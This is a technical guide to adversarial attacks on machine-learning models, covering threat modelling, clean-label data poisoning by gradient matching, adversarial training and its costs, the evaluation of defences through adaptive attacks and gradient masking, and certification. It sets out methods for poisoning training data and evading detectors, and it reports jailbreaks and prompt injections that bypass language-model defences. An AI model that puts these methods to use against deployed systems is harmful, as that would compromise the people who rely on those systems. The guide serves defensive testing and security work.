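Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the life-cycle stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. A developer can turn these into questions and answer them on a single page.

For gradient-based attacks, the attacker's access to the model and knowledge of it matter most. If a model runs on a customer's device, the customer can extract its weights from the software. NCSC points out that if several products contain the same model, an attacker with one copy can build an attack that works on all of them.

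The page should also describe what the attacker can change in terms of the application. A rule such as "any pixel may change by 3%" is easy to test but describes few real attackers. A malware author, for example, can add content to a file but must keep the file working, and specifying this can lead to a different choice of model.

Vassilev and colleagues give no advice on how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. The developer therefore has to roughly estimate how often attacks will come and how much harm a successful one would do. These estimates will be uncertain, but it is hard to justify or reject adversarial training without them.

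### When the model is wrong

The next decision is what limits to build into the system around the model. Besides fixed rules and human review, NCSC suggests writing down the range of values that the rest of the system should accept from the model. It acknowledges that such limits can also reduce the benefit of using a model.

A fraud in China shows how much the system around a model can matter. A government tax office used face recognition to validate invoices, and criminals obtained $77 million by using deepfakes to animate stolen photographs of other people. Training the face-recognition model to resist small pixel changes would probably have made no difference, since a good deepfake looks like the person it imitates. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) recommend registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic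 key for signing.

An independent check can prevent most of the harm from altered inputs, but only if the changes that fool the model do not also fool the check. If 50 of 100 altered inputs fool the model, a check that catches 90% of those leaves five. NCSC suggests combining models with different architectures, but adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. A camera that reads speed-limit signs and a map that stores the limit for each road make a better pair, because a sticker on a sign does not alter the map.

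Reviewers who see only the cases the model is uncertain about, as the analysts checking for phishing pages did, will miss its confident mistakes. Having a person review every payment above a set amount avoids this problem, because the attacker cannot lower the amount without giving up money.

### Output, size and parent model

Developers also have to decide how much of the model's output users will see. Where people need more than the prediction to notice faults, NCSC suggests showing the details on a dashboard while restricting programs' access to the underlying values. This makes it harder for a script to collect thousands of values and estimate a gradient from them. Other parts of the system can also reveal details about the model. For example, a web page that resizes pictures before uploading them reveals the input size the model expects.

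NCSC advises matching a model's capacity (how complicated a pattern it can express) to the amount and variety of its training data. A model that is too small makes mistakes on unusual inputs. One that is too large for its data behaves unreliably across wide regions of possible inputs where it saw no examples, and attackers can search those regions. NCSC recommends trying simple, interpretable models first, particularly for data in tables.

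The advice on model size may change if the developer plans to use adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained on adversarial images sometimes learned nothing useful, and that larger ones performed better. A developer should therefore choose the model size and the training method together.

Many developers fine-tune a pretrained parent model, which saves money, time and energy. The parent may contain a backdoor, and a publicly known parent gives attackers a good surrogate. A digital signature lets the developer confirm that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the model is free of weaknesses.

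### Poisoned data with correct labels

An attacker who can contribute training data can make the model learn a mistake. The crude way is to submit examples with wrong labels, which a second labeller may notice. The attacker can instead use gradient alignment, also called gradient matching, which leaves every label correct.

Suppose the attacker wants the finished model to accept one particular malicious file, the target. Training on the target with the label "harmless" would move the weights in the right direction, but the label is plainly wrong. The attacker instead looks for correctly labelled examples that move the weights in nearly the same direction, by minimising

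1 − cos( ∇_θ L(θ, x_target, y_wanted), Σᵢ ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) )

The first gradient is the one that training on the mislabelled target would produce. The second is the sum of the gradients from the attacker's examples xᵢ, each with its correct label yᵢ and a small change δᵢ. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker adjusts the changes to bring the cosine as close to 1 as the perturbation budget permits. Each training step on the poisoned examples then changes the model roughly as a step on the mislabelled target would.

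A logistic classifier shows why this works. If the classifier gives a file labelled "harmless" a probability p of being malicious, the gradient for that file is p times its list of features, so two such gradients align when the files share features. Say the target has 20 of 100 possible features, each recorded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For a harmless file that also has 20 features, the cosine between the two gradients is 15/20, or 0.75, if the files share 15 features, and 0.2 if they share four.

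With p = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on the first file lowers the target's score by 0.1 × 0.5 × 15 = 0.75, ignoring the classifier's constant. A step on the second file lowers it by 0.2. The best poison is therefore a harmless file that contains many of the target's features. Other training examples raise the score again, so the attacker needs enough poisoned files to outweigh them.

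With a deep network, comparing lists of features is not enough, and the attacker needs the formula. The final weights don't exist when the attacker prepares the data, so the attacker has to get the gradients from a surrogate model. Protecting the developer's weights therefore doesn't prevent this attack. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) used it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Changing about 0.1% of the training images made newly trained networks mislabel a chosen, unaltered photograph.

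### What dataset checks can catch

Checking labels doesn't catch this kind of poison. If 1,000 files in a million contain gradient-made changes, a random audit of 1,000 files has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, but the auditor will find its label correct and pass it. Asking several people to label each file has the same limitation.

Raff and colleagues propose signing each example together with its label, so that any later change to either invalidates the signature. This protects data the developer already holds, and the developer can return to an earlier, trusted version after an attack. As they acknowledge, an attacker can still alter an example before anyone labels it, and the developer would then sign the poisoned example.

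Other methods NCSC lists are clustering, which looks for examples that differ from others in their class; pruning, which removes unneeded parts of a trained model; and techniques that try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. Researchers have tested most of these only in academic settings, and NCSC suggests them as a last resort for developers who have to use untrusted data. It prefers a smaller trusted dataset or synthetic data, although synthetic data can carry over flaws from whatever generated it.

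Knowing who supplied the data is more useful against poisoned data that is correctly labelled. If labellers can't be vetted, NCSC advises splitting the dataset so that none of them sees a large part of it. The same idea works for contributors. If a developer takes at most ten files from each account, an attacker who needs 1,000 poisoned files must run 100 accounts.

Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as an unrealistic threat to an average company. They argue that it often fails in careful evaluations, and that an attacker who must change a lot of data has better uses for the effort. The ImageNet result weakens the second point, since one image in a thousand is not a lot. However, the researchers could put their images directly into the training set, whereas a real attacker has to guess what the developer will collect. The risk is therefore much greater for a model that learns from its users'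 uploads than for one trained on a closed archive.

### How adversarial training works

Once the data are ready, the developer can train the model in the ordinary way or train it to withstand attack. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective of adversarial training as two nested problems:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker takes an input x with correct label y and looks for the change δ, within the budget ε, that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the developer looks for the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data (E denotes the average). Ordinary training has the same outer problem with δ fixed at zero.

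Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent:

1. Take a batch of training examples and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Run K steps of the attack on each example, with the weights fixed.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the weights on the altered examples, keeping the original labels, and update the weights to lower the loss.

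The program makes new adversarial examples for every batch because each update to the weights changes which inputs cause the model to make errors. NCSC describes adversarial training as a kind of data augmentation, which usually means adding altered copies of the data, such as rotated or cropped images, to a dataset. That description could mislead a developer into generating adversarial examples once and storing them. The final model would then have been trained only against attacks on earlier versions of itself.

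For the 100-feature classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer, because the worst change shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training therefore favours weights that keep this sum small. A deep network has no such formula, and a weak inner loop can produce a model that only looks robust. Mądry and colleagues trained a network against the one-step fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack and none under projected gradient descent.

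### What adversarial training costs

Each of the K steps in the inner loop takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes another of each. Training therefore needs about K + 1 times the usual computation. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, so a run that would normally take one day takes about eight. Raff and colleagues give a much higher estimate of 100 to more than 1,000 times the computation for an ordinary model. The inner loop alone does not explain that estimate, although larger networks and extra training data also add computation. The extra computation is needed again each time the model is retrained.

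Ordinary accuracy falls for a different reason. Raff and colleagues explain that robust models don't use weak signals that help prediction but are easy to exploit. For example, a dataset might have one strong feature and 100 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and indicates the right class 90% of the time. Each weak feature averages +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.2.

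Adding up the weak features gives a classifier that is 99.4% accurate, because the errors largely cancel. But an attacker who can move every feature by 0.1 turns an average of +0.05 into −0.05, and accuracy falls to 0.6%. A change of 0.1 barely affects the strong feature. Adversarial training makes the model rely on that feature instead, which gives 90% accuracy with or without the attack. On ordinary inputs, that is 9.4 points lower than without adversarial training.

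Results on real images are less extreme. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still classify correctly under a standard set of attacks. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10 and an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. Two entries from 2024 led that ranking in early 2025. One came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues. The other, *MeanSparse* by Amini and colleagues, added a processing step to an adversarially trained network.

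| CIFAR-10 model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench's ordinarily trained baseline | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 (their own, weaker test) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| *MeanSparse*, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Over seven years, researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy on unaltered images, but the best of these models still misclassified about a quarter of the images under attack. The trade-off is also larger than it looks against this baseline, since the best ordinary classifiers get nearly 100% on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with bigger models and more data. They found that people do no better, because some altered images no longer clearly show the original object.

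Robustness carries over only partly to budgets the model was not trained on. When Mądry and colleagues tested their handwritten-digit model beyond its training budget of 0.3, accuracy dropped sharply. Accuracy can drop just as sharply when the norm changes. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network on L∞ changes of 0.03. It kept about 51% accuracy against those, but only about 16% against attacks limited by the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Training on three norms together produced 47% accuracy against all three. Developers should train on every kind of alteration they know attackers might use, and expect less protection against any they leave out.

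### When is a robust model worth its price?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should spend their effort on the surrounding system instead. They support this with a simple cost model. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust one gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is wrong on attacks no more often than on anything else. The two models then cost the same when

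c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = A·p. If A is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate, and few robust models lose so little.

The answer is very different when attacks do more harm than ordinary errors. If r is the ratio c_a/c_n, the solution to the same equation is z = r·p·A / (1 − p + r·p). The table shows the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting, in percentage points, for an ordinary model that is 95% accurate.

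| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Raff and colleagues recognise that the costs of attacks and other errors may differ by orders of magnitude. A customer who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, while a fraudster has already moved the money abroad. Their general recommendation therefore depends heavily on attacks being rare, or no more expensive than other errors.

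One of their assumptions favours the robust model. On CIFAR-10, the best models fail on a quarter of attacks but 6% of ordinary images. If R is robust accuracy, the break-even loss becomes z = r·p·R / (1 − p). With R = 0.75 and a loss of six points, the robust model breaks even when attacks make up about 7% of all inputs at equal costs, or about 0.08% if each attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error. To cover the extra cost of training as well, at equal costs in the original model, an error must cost more than D/(A·p − z), where D is the extra training cost divided by the number of predictions. If z is larger than A·p, the training cost can't be recovered.

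Raff and colleagues prefer to lower p. They recommend requiring users to register with a credit card, adding rules that are hard to subvert, and retraining often enough that attacks go out of date. They also suggest carefully checking a random sample of predictions. If 3,000 checked predictions contain no successful attack, the true rate is very likely below 0.1%, which gives the developer a measured value for the calculation. The check works only if the person doing it would recognise the correct answer.

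Their examples make the argument persuasive for many systems. Someone who can secretly alter a medical scan could more easily alter the patient's record. Wearing a hat with an adversarial pattern to avoid face recognition attracts human guards' attention. But p can change with circumstances. A malware detector may face no gradient-based attacks for years, then thousands in a week after someone publishes a tool for making them.

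Their treatment of white-box attacks is less convincing. They rate white-box evasion as impractical and put its probability near zero, arguing that an attacker with that much access has easier options. This is reasonable for a model on a well-guarded server, but not for one that customers can download, such as the antivirus product for home computers that is one of their own eight cases. For that case they say robust methods are among the few workable remedies. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products, and they expect attacks on models to become more attractive as ordinary security improves.

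### A detector without a dedicated defence

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* proposes choosing a hard-to-attack architecture for network intrusion detection instead of using adversarial training, which takes more computation. elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of a public network-traffic dataset. The networks had one to five hidden layers, between 12 and 123 input features, and one of three activation functions (the formulas that determine each unit's output). The researchers attacked these networks with the fast gradient sign method and two iterated methods, giving the attacker full access to the weights.

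Deeper networks were easier to fool on average, and so were networks with more features. However, at some budgets the models with 12 features did worse than those with 30, probably because each of the 12 had so much influence on the output. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made little difference. Attackers had much less success against networks that used the activation function ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input, than against those that used the two smooth alternatives.

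The recommended design has one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU. After eight seconds of training, it achieved an F1 score of 0.995 on ordinary traffic, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The researchers compared it with adversarially trained networks that had four and five hidden layers and used all 123 features. When attackers could change each numerical feature by up to half a standard deviation (a budget of 0.5), attacks on the small model succeeded less than 30% of the time. Success rates peaked above 50% and 60% against the deep ReLU networks and approached 100% against the deep networks with smooth activations.

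This comparison changes the depth, the number of features and the training method at once. The study reports no small model with adversarial training, so it cannot show that a small model gains nothing from it. It also does not specify the attacks or budget used to train the deep networks, and a poor choice of either would make adversarial training look worse than it is.

elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, in which the gradient becomes useless to the attacker but adversarial examples still exist. A unit that outputs zero passes no gradient back, which leaves the attacker with less information about how to change the input. If this explanation is correct, an attacker could bypass the masking by computing gradients on a surrogate with smooth activations and sending the resulting adversarial examples to the ReLU model. elShehaby and Matrawy did not test this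 attack.

The finding about features is better supported, because it agrees with the arithmetic of linear models. Cutting 123 features to 30 reduces the largest possible shift in a linear score by about three quarters if the weights stay the same size. Removing features that add nothing to detection also makes training faster. A developer could reasonably remove them and still test whether adversarial training improves the smaller model.

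### A model that screens uploads for malware

A file-sharing company, for example, might want a model to screen a million uploads a day. Its threat model describes an attacker who wants to get one malicious file to another customer. The attacker can open accounts, upload repeatedly and see whether each file goes through. They can add content to a file freely, but must keep the malicious part working. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the attacker can estimate its gradients or use those of a substitute model. If the company also puts the model in a desktop program, the attacker can compute exact gradients.

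A missed file could infect a customer's whole network, so the company shouldn't rely on the model alone. It can refuse file types that its customers don't need, and open suspicious files in an isolated environment to watch what they do, since padding a file with harmless text doesn't change what it does when it runs. Any rules added alongside the model need as much scrutiny as the model itself. Raff and colleagues describe an attack on Cylance, an antivirus product that combined a learned detector with a list of known harmless software, intended to prevent false alarms. They credit the attack to Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, who exploited the list by adding strings associated with the harmless software to malware, which the product then accepted.

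The company needs to tell uploaders only whether it has accepted a file. It can also design the model to block the attacker's easiest move, which is adding content. If every feature counts something present in the file and every weight is zero or positive, added content can never lower the malware score, so no gradient, whether exact, estimated or borrowed, will reveal an addition that helps the attacker. However, no content can then count as evidence that a file is harmless, which will cause more false alarms. The guarantee also fails if the attacker rewrites or compresses the malicious part so that its features disappear. Raff and colleagues note that commonly available "packing" tools already do this.

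If the company trains on its customers' uploads, an attacker can upload harmless files that resemble a planned piece of malware, so that the model learns to accept the malware too. Labelling the files correctly does not prevent this. The company can limit how many files each account contributes, keep older versions of the dataset, and check whether a newly trained model accepts known malware that the previous model blocked.

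Suppose the remaining option, adversarial training, lowers ordinary accuracy by one percentage point and stops 75% of attacks, and that 100 of the million daily uploads are gradient-based attacks. The company would prevent 75 infections and make about 10,000 extra errors a day. That is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least 133 times as much harm as an ordinary error, before counting the cost of training. It may well be worthwhile if most of the extra errors are false alarms that take a minute to resolve, but the company would need staff to resolve up to 10,000 of them a day.

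If programs and documents with macros make up 2% of uploads and carry nearly all the malware, the company can use the robust model on only those files. This cuts the extra errors to about 200 a day and still stops most of the 75 attacks. The break-even ratio falls from 133 to about 3.

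## How can testing show whether a model resists gradient-based attacks?

Developers can judge whether adversarial training is worthwhile by attacking their own model and measuring the share of attacks it stops. If a model labels 100 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 40 of them, its robust accuracy on those images is at most 60%. It could be much lower, because a better attack might also have worked on some of the other 60.

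A weak attack can make almost any model look robust. For example, random changes of 0.1 almost never flip the label of the 100-feature classifier, but one gradient step of the same size does. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. Testing can't prove that no attack works, so the value of a test depends on how hard the tester tried to break the model.

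### Enough steps, enough attempts

A test starts from the threat model. Athalye and colleagues give an example of a claim precise enough to check: 90% accuracy against L∞ changes of up to 0.031, when the attacker has full white-box access. Even if the developer keeps the weights secret, Athalye and colleagues would let the tester know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. They also reject limits on computing time, since a model isn't more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

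The tester then runs projected gradient descent, with enough steps for the loss to stop rising. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this matters. One defence it examines combined several networks trained to disagree in their less likely answers. Its developers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.01, using ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel could therefore change by the full budget only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages.

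| Attack on the same model | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original test, 10 steps | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack added | 5% |
| The different attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running the first attack for more than 250 steps made no further difference, which suggested that it had reached its limit. The second attack, like decision-based attacks, starts from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original. The developers had also used several attacks, but three of them were close variants of one another and were likely to fail on the same images.

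A tester who runs several attacks should count an input as robust only if it survives all of them. Suppose three attacks each fool the model on 30 of 100 images, and no image is affected by more than one attack. Each attack alone suggests a robust accuracy of 70%, but only ten images survive all three. AutoAttack, a widely used test program, automates this approach with an ensemble of attacks that need no tuning. RobustBench uses it as its standard test, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

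### Gradient masking

Running an attack for more steps doesn't help if the gradient is useless. Suppose a developer makes the 100-feature classifier round its score to the nearest 0.001 before choosing a label. The rounded score is constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method then returns the input unchanged, and projected gradient descent never leaves its starting point. A tester who ran only these attacks would report perfect robustness, even though moving each feature by 0.1 against the sign of its weight still takes the score from +0.5 to −0.5.

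The tester can estimate the gradient as a black-box attacker does, by changing a feature slightly and measuring how the score changes. Each change must be large enough to show up after rounding; here 0.1 is enough, but 0.001 is too small. The tester can also keep the rounding when computing the score and ignore it when computing the derivative, which Athalye and colleagues call "backward pass differentiable approximation". This works when a smooth function approximates the operation that blocks the gradient.

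Randomness can also mask a gradient. One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was a poor guide to the next. Its developers said an attack over many more random choices was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices at each step of their attack, a technique called expectation over transformation, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

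A randomised defence also gives an attacker a new chance of success each time they submit the same image. Tramèr and colleagues found that one such defence misclassified even unaltered images 5–10% of the time, with different errors on each run. If each submission has an independent 10% chance of error, an attacker who sends the same image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one wrong answer.

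Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a test has run into masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

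Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, seemed more robust than it was because its developers tested it with a weak attack. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and small changes to the pixel usually leave the row unchanged. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its developers' white-box attack. Adversarial examples made for another model cut that to 67%, which should not happen if the white-box attack is effective. Athalye and colleagues then used a smooth approximation of the encoding and reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust, probably because its developers had trained it against their own weak attack.

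Another defence, based on error-correcting codes, kept nearly 40% accuracy under attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.5. On pixel values from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than guess among the ten classes. The defence's developers took the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found a chain of exponentials and logarithms that should have cancelled out but made the gradient numerically unstable.

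A model can mask its gradients without showing any of these five signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had started to treat the signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise. If a model does show one of the signs, it needs to be tested with a better attack.

### Attacks that need no gradient

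The most direct check for masking is an attack that uses only the model's scores or labels. This is practical because Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per adversarial example. Testing 1,000 inputs would take about a million runs of the model.

Tramèr and colleagues used this idea on a defence that deliberately masks gradients. The defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the scores jump. Ordinary projected gradient descent found adversarial examples only by chance. The researchers instead averaged out the jumps, using 20,000 random changes to estimate the overall slope around each point. Accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

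The developers of that defence had tested it with transfer attacks, which use gradients from another model, and considered these the strongest black-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, saying that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such a test cannot normally disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

### Adaptive attacks

The last and hardest stage is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. For example, if the defence uses a detector to reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them correctly, the tester must find an input that both fools the classifier and gets past the detector.

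Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, did this by treating "adversarial" as one more class. If Z_j(x) is the classifier's score for class j, and D(x) is positive when the detector raises an alarm, the extra class gets the score

(D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_j(x)

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 8. The extra class scores 12 and wins when D = 0.5, but scores 4 and loses when D = −0.5. An attack that makes the combined function output any other wrong label has therefore also evaded the detector. One detector caught 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attack was not designed to evade it. Attacking the combined function succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

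A first attempt at an adaptive attack can fail too, making a weak defence look useful. A different detector ran the network repeatedly with random units switched off and raised an alarm if the answers varied. When Carlini and Wagner tried the same approach against it, the detector still caught 60% of their adversarial examples. They traced the failure to their loss function, whose parts were on such different scales that gradient descent worked badly. They then looked for changes that made many randomly reduced copies of the network give the same wrong label at once, and this succeeded 98% of the time.

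They still considered it the best of the ten detectors they tested. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, though people still couldn't see them.

Tramèr and colleagues advise keeping adaptive attacks simple. Complicated defences often depend on one or two components, and attacking only those is easier to get right than attacking every component. They also check that the loss measures what the attacker wants, because a loss can be high on an input that the model still classifies correctly. For one detector, they noticed that standard attacks produce images with either unusually high confidence or an unusually narrow margin. They therefore altered the image to match the scores of an ordinary image from another class, so that neither its confidence nor its margin would be unusual.

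### Three evaluations of published defences

Between 2017 and 2020, three groups of researchers re-tested defences that others had published. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods and evaded them all. Five of the methods added no robustness against a white-box attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences at a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. The stronger of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

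By 2020, developers were testing nearly all new defences with their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues still showed that all thirteen defences they chose were less robust than claimed.

| Defence (CIFAR-10) | L∞ budget | Developers' result | Result of the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the largest values, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% accuracy | Under 5% |
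| Networks trained to disagree | 0.01 | 48.4% accuracy | 0% |
| Mixing each input with other images | 8/255 | About 57% accuracy | 43.9% |
| Detector based on added noise | 8/255 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% |

In the fourth row, the underlying model was adversarially trained and had 42.5% accuracy without the defence, so the mixing had added almost nothing.

In the three studies, 30 of the 32 defences were much weaker than their developers had believed. Researchers choosing defences they expected to break explains little of this result, because Athalye and colleagues covered every eligible paper at the conference, and Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs for variety before knowing the results. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. The developers had usually reused an adaptive attack from earlier work without changing it to suit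 the new defence.

Combining weak defences doesn't make a model resistant either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of detectors and found that they were not significantly more resistant than the individual detectors.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer evaluations also find that defences do worse against attackers who know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested ways to clean up images before a web-shopping agent acts on them. With JPEG compression as the defence, the agent kept 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about the compression, and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise as the defence, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The attacker who knew about the JPEG compression used backward pass differentiable approximation, which Athalye and colleagues had used against the same defence in 2018.

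For language models, the attacks are usually jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tests twelve defences against them, using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human ingenuity. The attacks got past most of the defences at high rates, even though most of the defences' original tests had found almost no successful attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) mentions another evaluation that bypassed all eight defences examined. Gradients were only one of several methods used in this work, so a tester who uses only gradients will probably overestimate a language model's resistance.

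*AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a fixed set of prompt injections rarely succeeded against one recent model even without a defence, so every defence tested on that model appeared close to perfect. A developer should attack the undefended model first to find out whether the test can detect any difference a defence makes.

Adversarial training has held up better in these re-tests than most other defences, but it still has the drawbacks described earlier, including narrow coverage. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

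### Test tools and red teams

Automated tools make the standard part of a test easy to run and repeat. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for example, supplies ready-made attacks and defences. Running these tools throughout development, as the NCSC recommends, would catch changes that accidentally weaken a model.

Tools also make it practical to test many kinds of changes to the input. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark that ran nine attacks at 20 strengths against 16 models, or 180 tests per model. When only the worst result across all attacks counted, robustness was below random guessing. A good score on one norm and budget is therefore weak evidence about other norms and budgets.

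AI agents may make it possible to automate adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues say this cannot be done because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the paper and code for each of 75 defence implementations and asked them to break it. The agent that did best on simplified teaching versions broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real research code. Another agent broke 54% and 21% respectively. The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the figures probably understate what newer models can do. As with any other failed attack, an agent's failure to break a defence is still only weak evidence that the defence works.

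A red team is a group of people who attack a system on its owner's behalf. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, human attackers succeeded in scenarios where a fixed set of attacks had failed. Red teams can also examine parts of the system outside the model, such as an upload page or a list of trusted files.

How much a red team finds depends on what the developer gives it. Tramèr and colleagues found the numerical fault in the error-correcting defence by reading its code. In another case, the code showed that the developers had run a weaker adaptive attack than the one their appendix described. A red team with only a login to the finished product could easily miss both problems. For a worst-case test before release, the developer should hand over the weights, the code and a description of every defence, and choose testers who did not build the model.

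### What a release report should state

A robustness figure means little without the conditions of the test. The file-sharing company from the previous section might write:

> "We tested 1,000 malicious files chosen at random from last year's uploads. The attacker had the weights and could add up to 10 kilobytes to each file. The model still caught 750 files (75%, 95% interval: 72% to 78%). We ran a gradient-based attack with 500 steps and five restarts, an attack without gradients, and an attack designed for this model. Doubling the number of steps changed the result by less than one percentage point."

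A reader cannot tell from the number of steps alone whether the attack had finished improving. For attacks that use queries, the report should also give the number of queries per input.

A smaller sample gives a wider interval. With 60 files instead of 1,000, the same 75% would have an interval of roughly 64% to 86%. The JPEG result above came from 60 web pages, and *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* gives intervals of 28.3% to 51.7% before the adaptive attack and 1.7% to 16.7% after it. These intervals don't overlap, so the drop is clear even though neither figure is precise.

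The confidence interval accounts only for the random choice of test inputs. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of less than one percentage point, yet the 80% claimed for thermometer encoding fell to 30% under a better attack. A larger sample would not have revealed the error, and no formula gives the probability that a better attack exists. The best a test report can do is list both the attacks that failed and those that worked, so that readers can judge how thorough the search was.

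A test report on a detector should also give its false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly rejects. Carlini and Wagner tested one type of detector on CIFAR-10 and found that it had to reject 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of attacks. They recommend reporting the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Outsiders can check a claim that a model resists attacks only if they can run the model. Carlini, Rando and their co-authors tried to reproduce 211 papers on defences with published code, and succeeded with 46 after a few hours' work on each.

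## What can be proved about a model's resistance?

Even if an attack fails, a better one might succeed. A certificate rules this out for one input by proving that no change within a stated perturbation budget alters the model's output on that input. The proof covers every altered input within the budget, so it holds however an attacker gets gradients, and against methods not yet invented.

Researchers summarize a whole model's certificates by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. The model's robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under a tested attack. If certified accuracy is 60% and the best attack leaves 70% of the test inputs correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%.

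### Bounds on the 100-feature classifier

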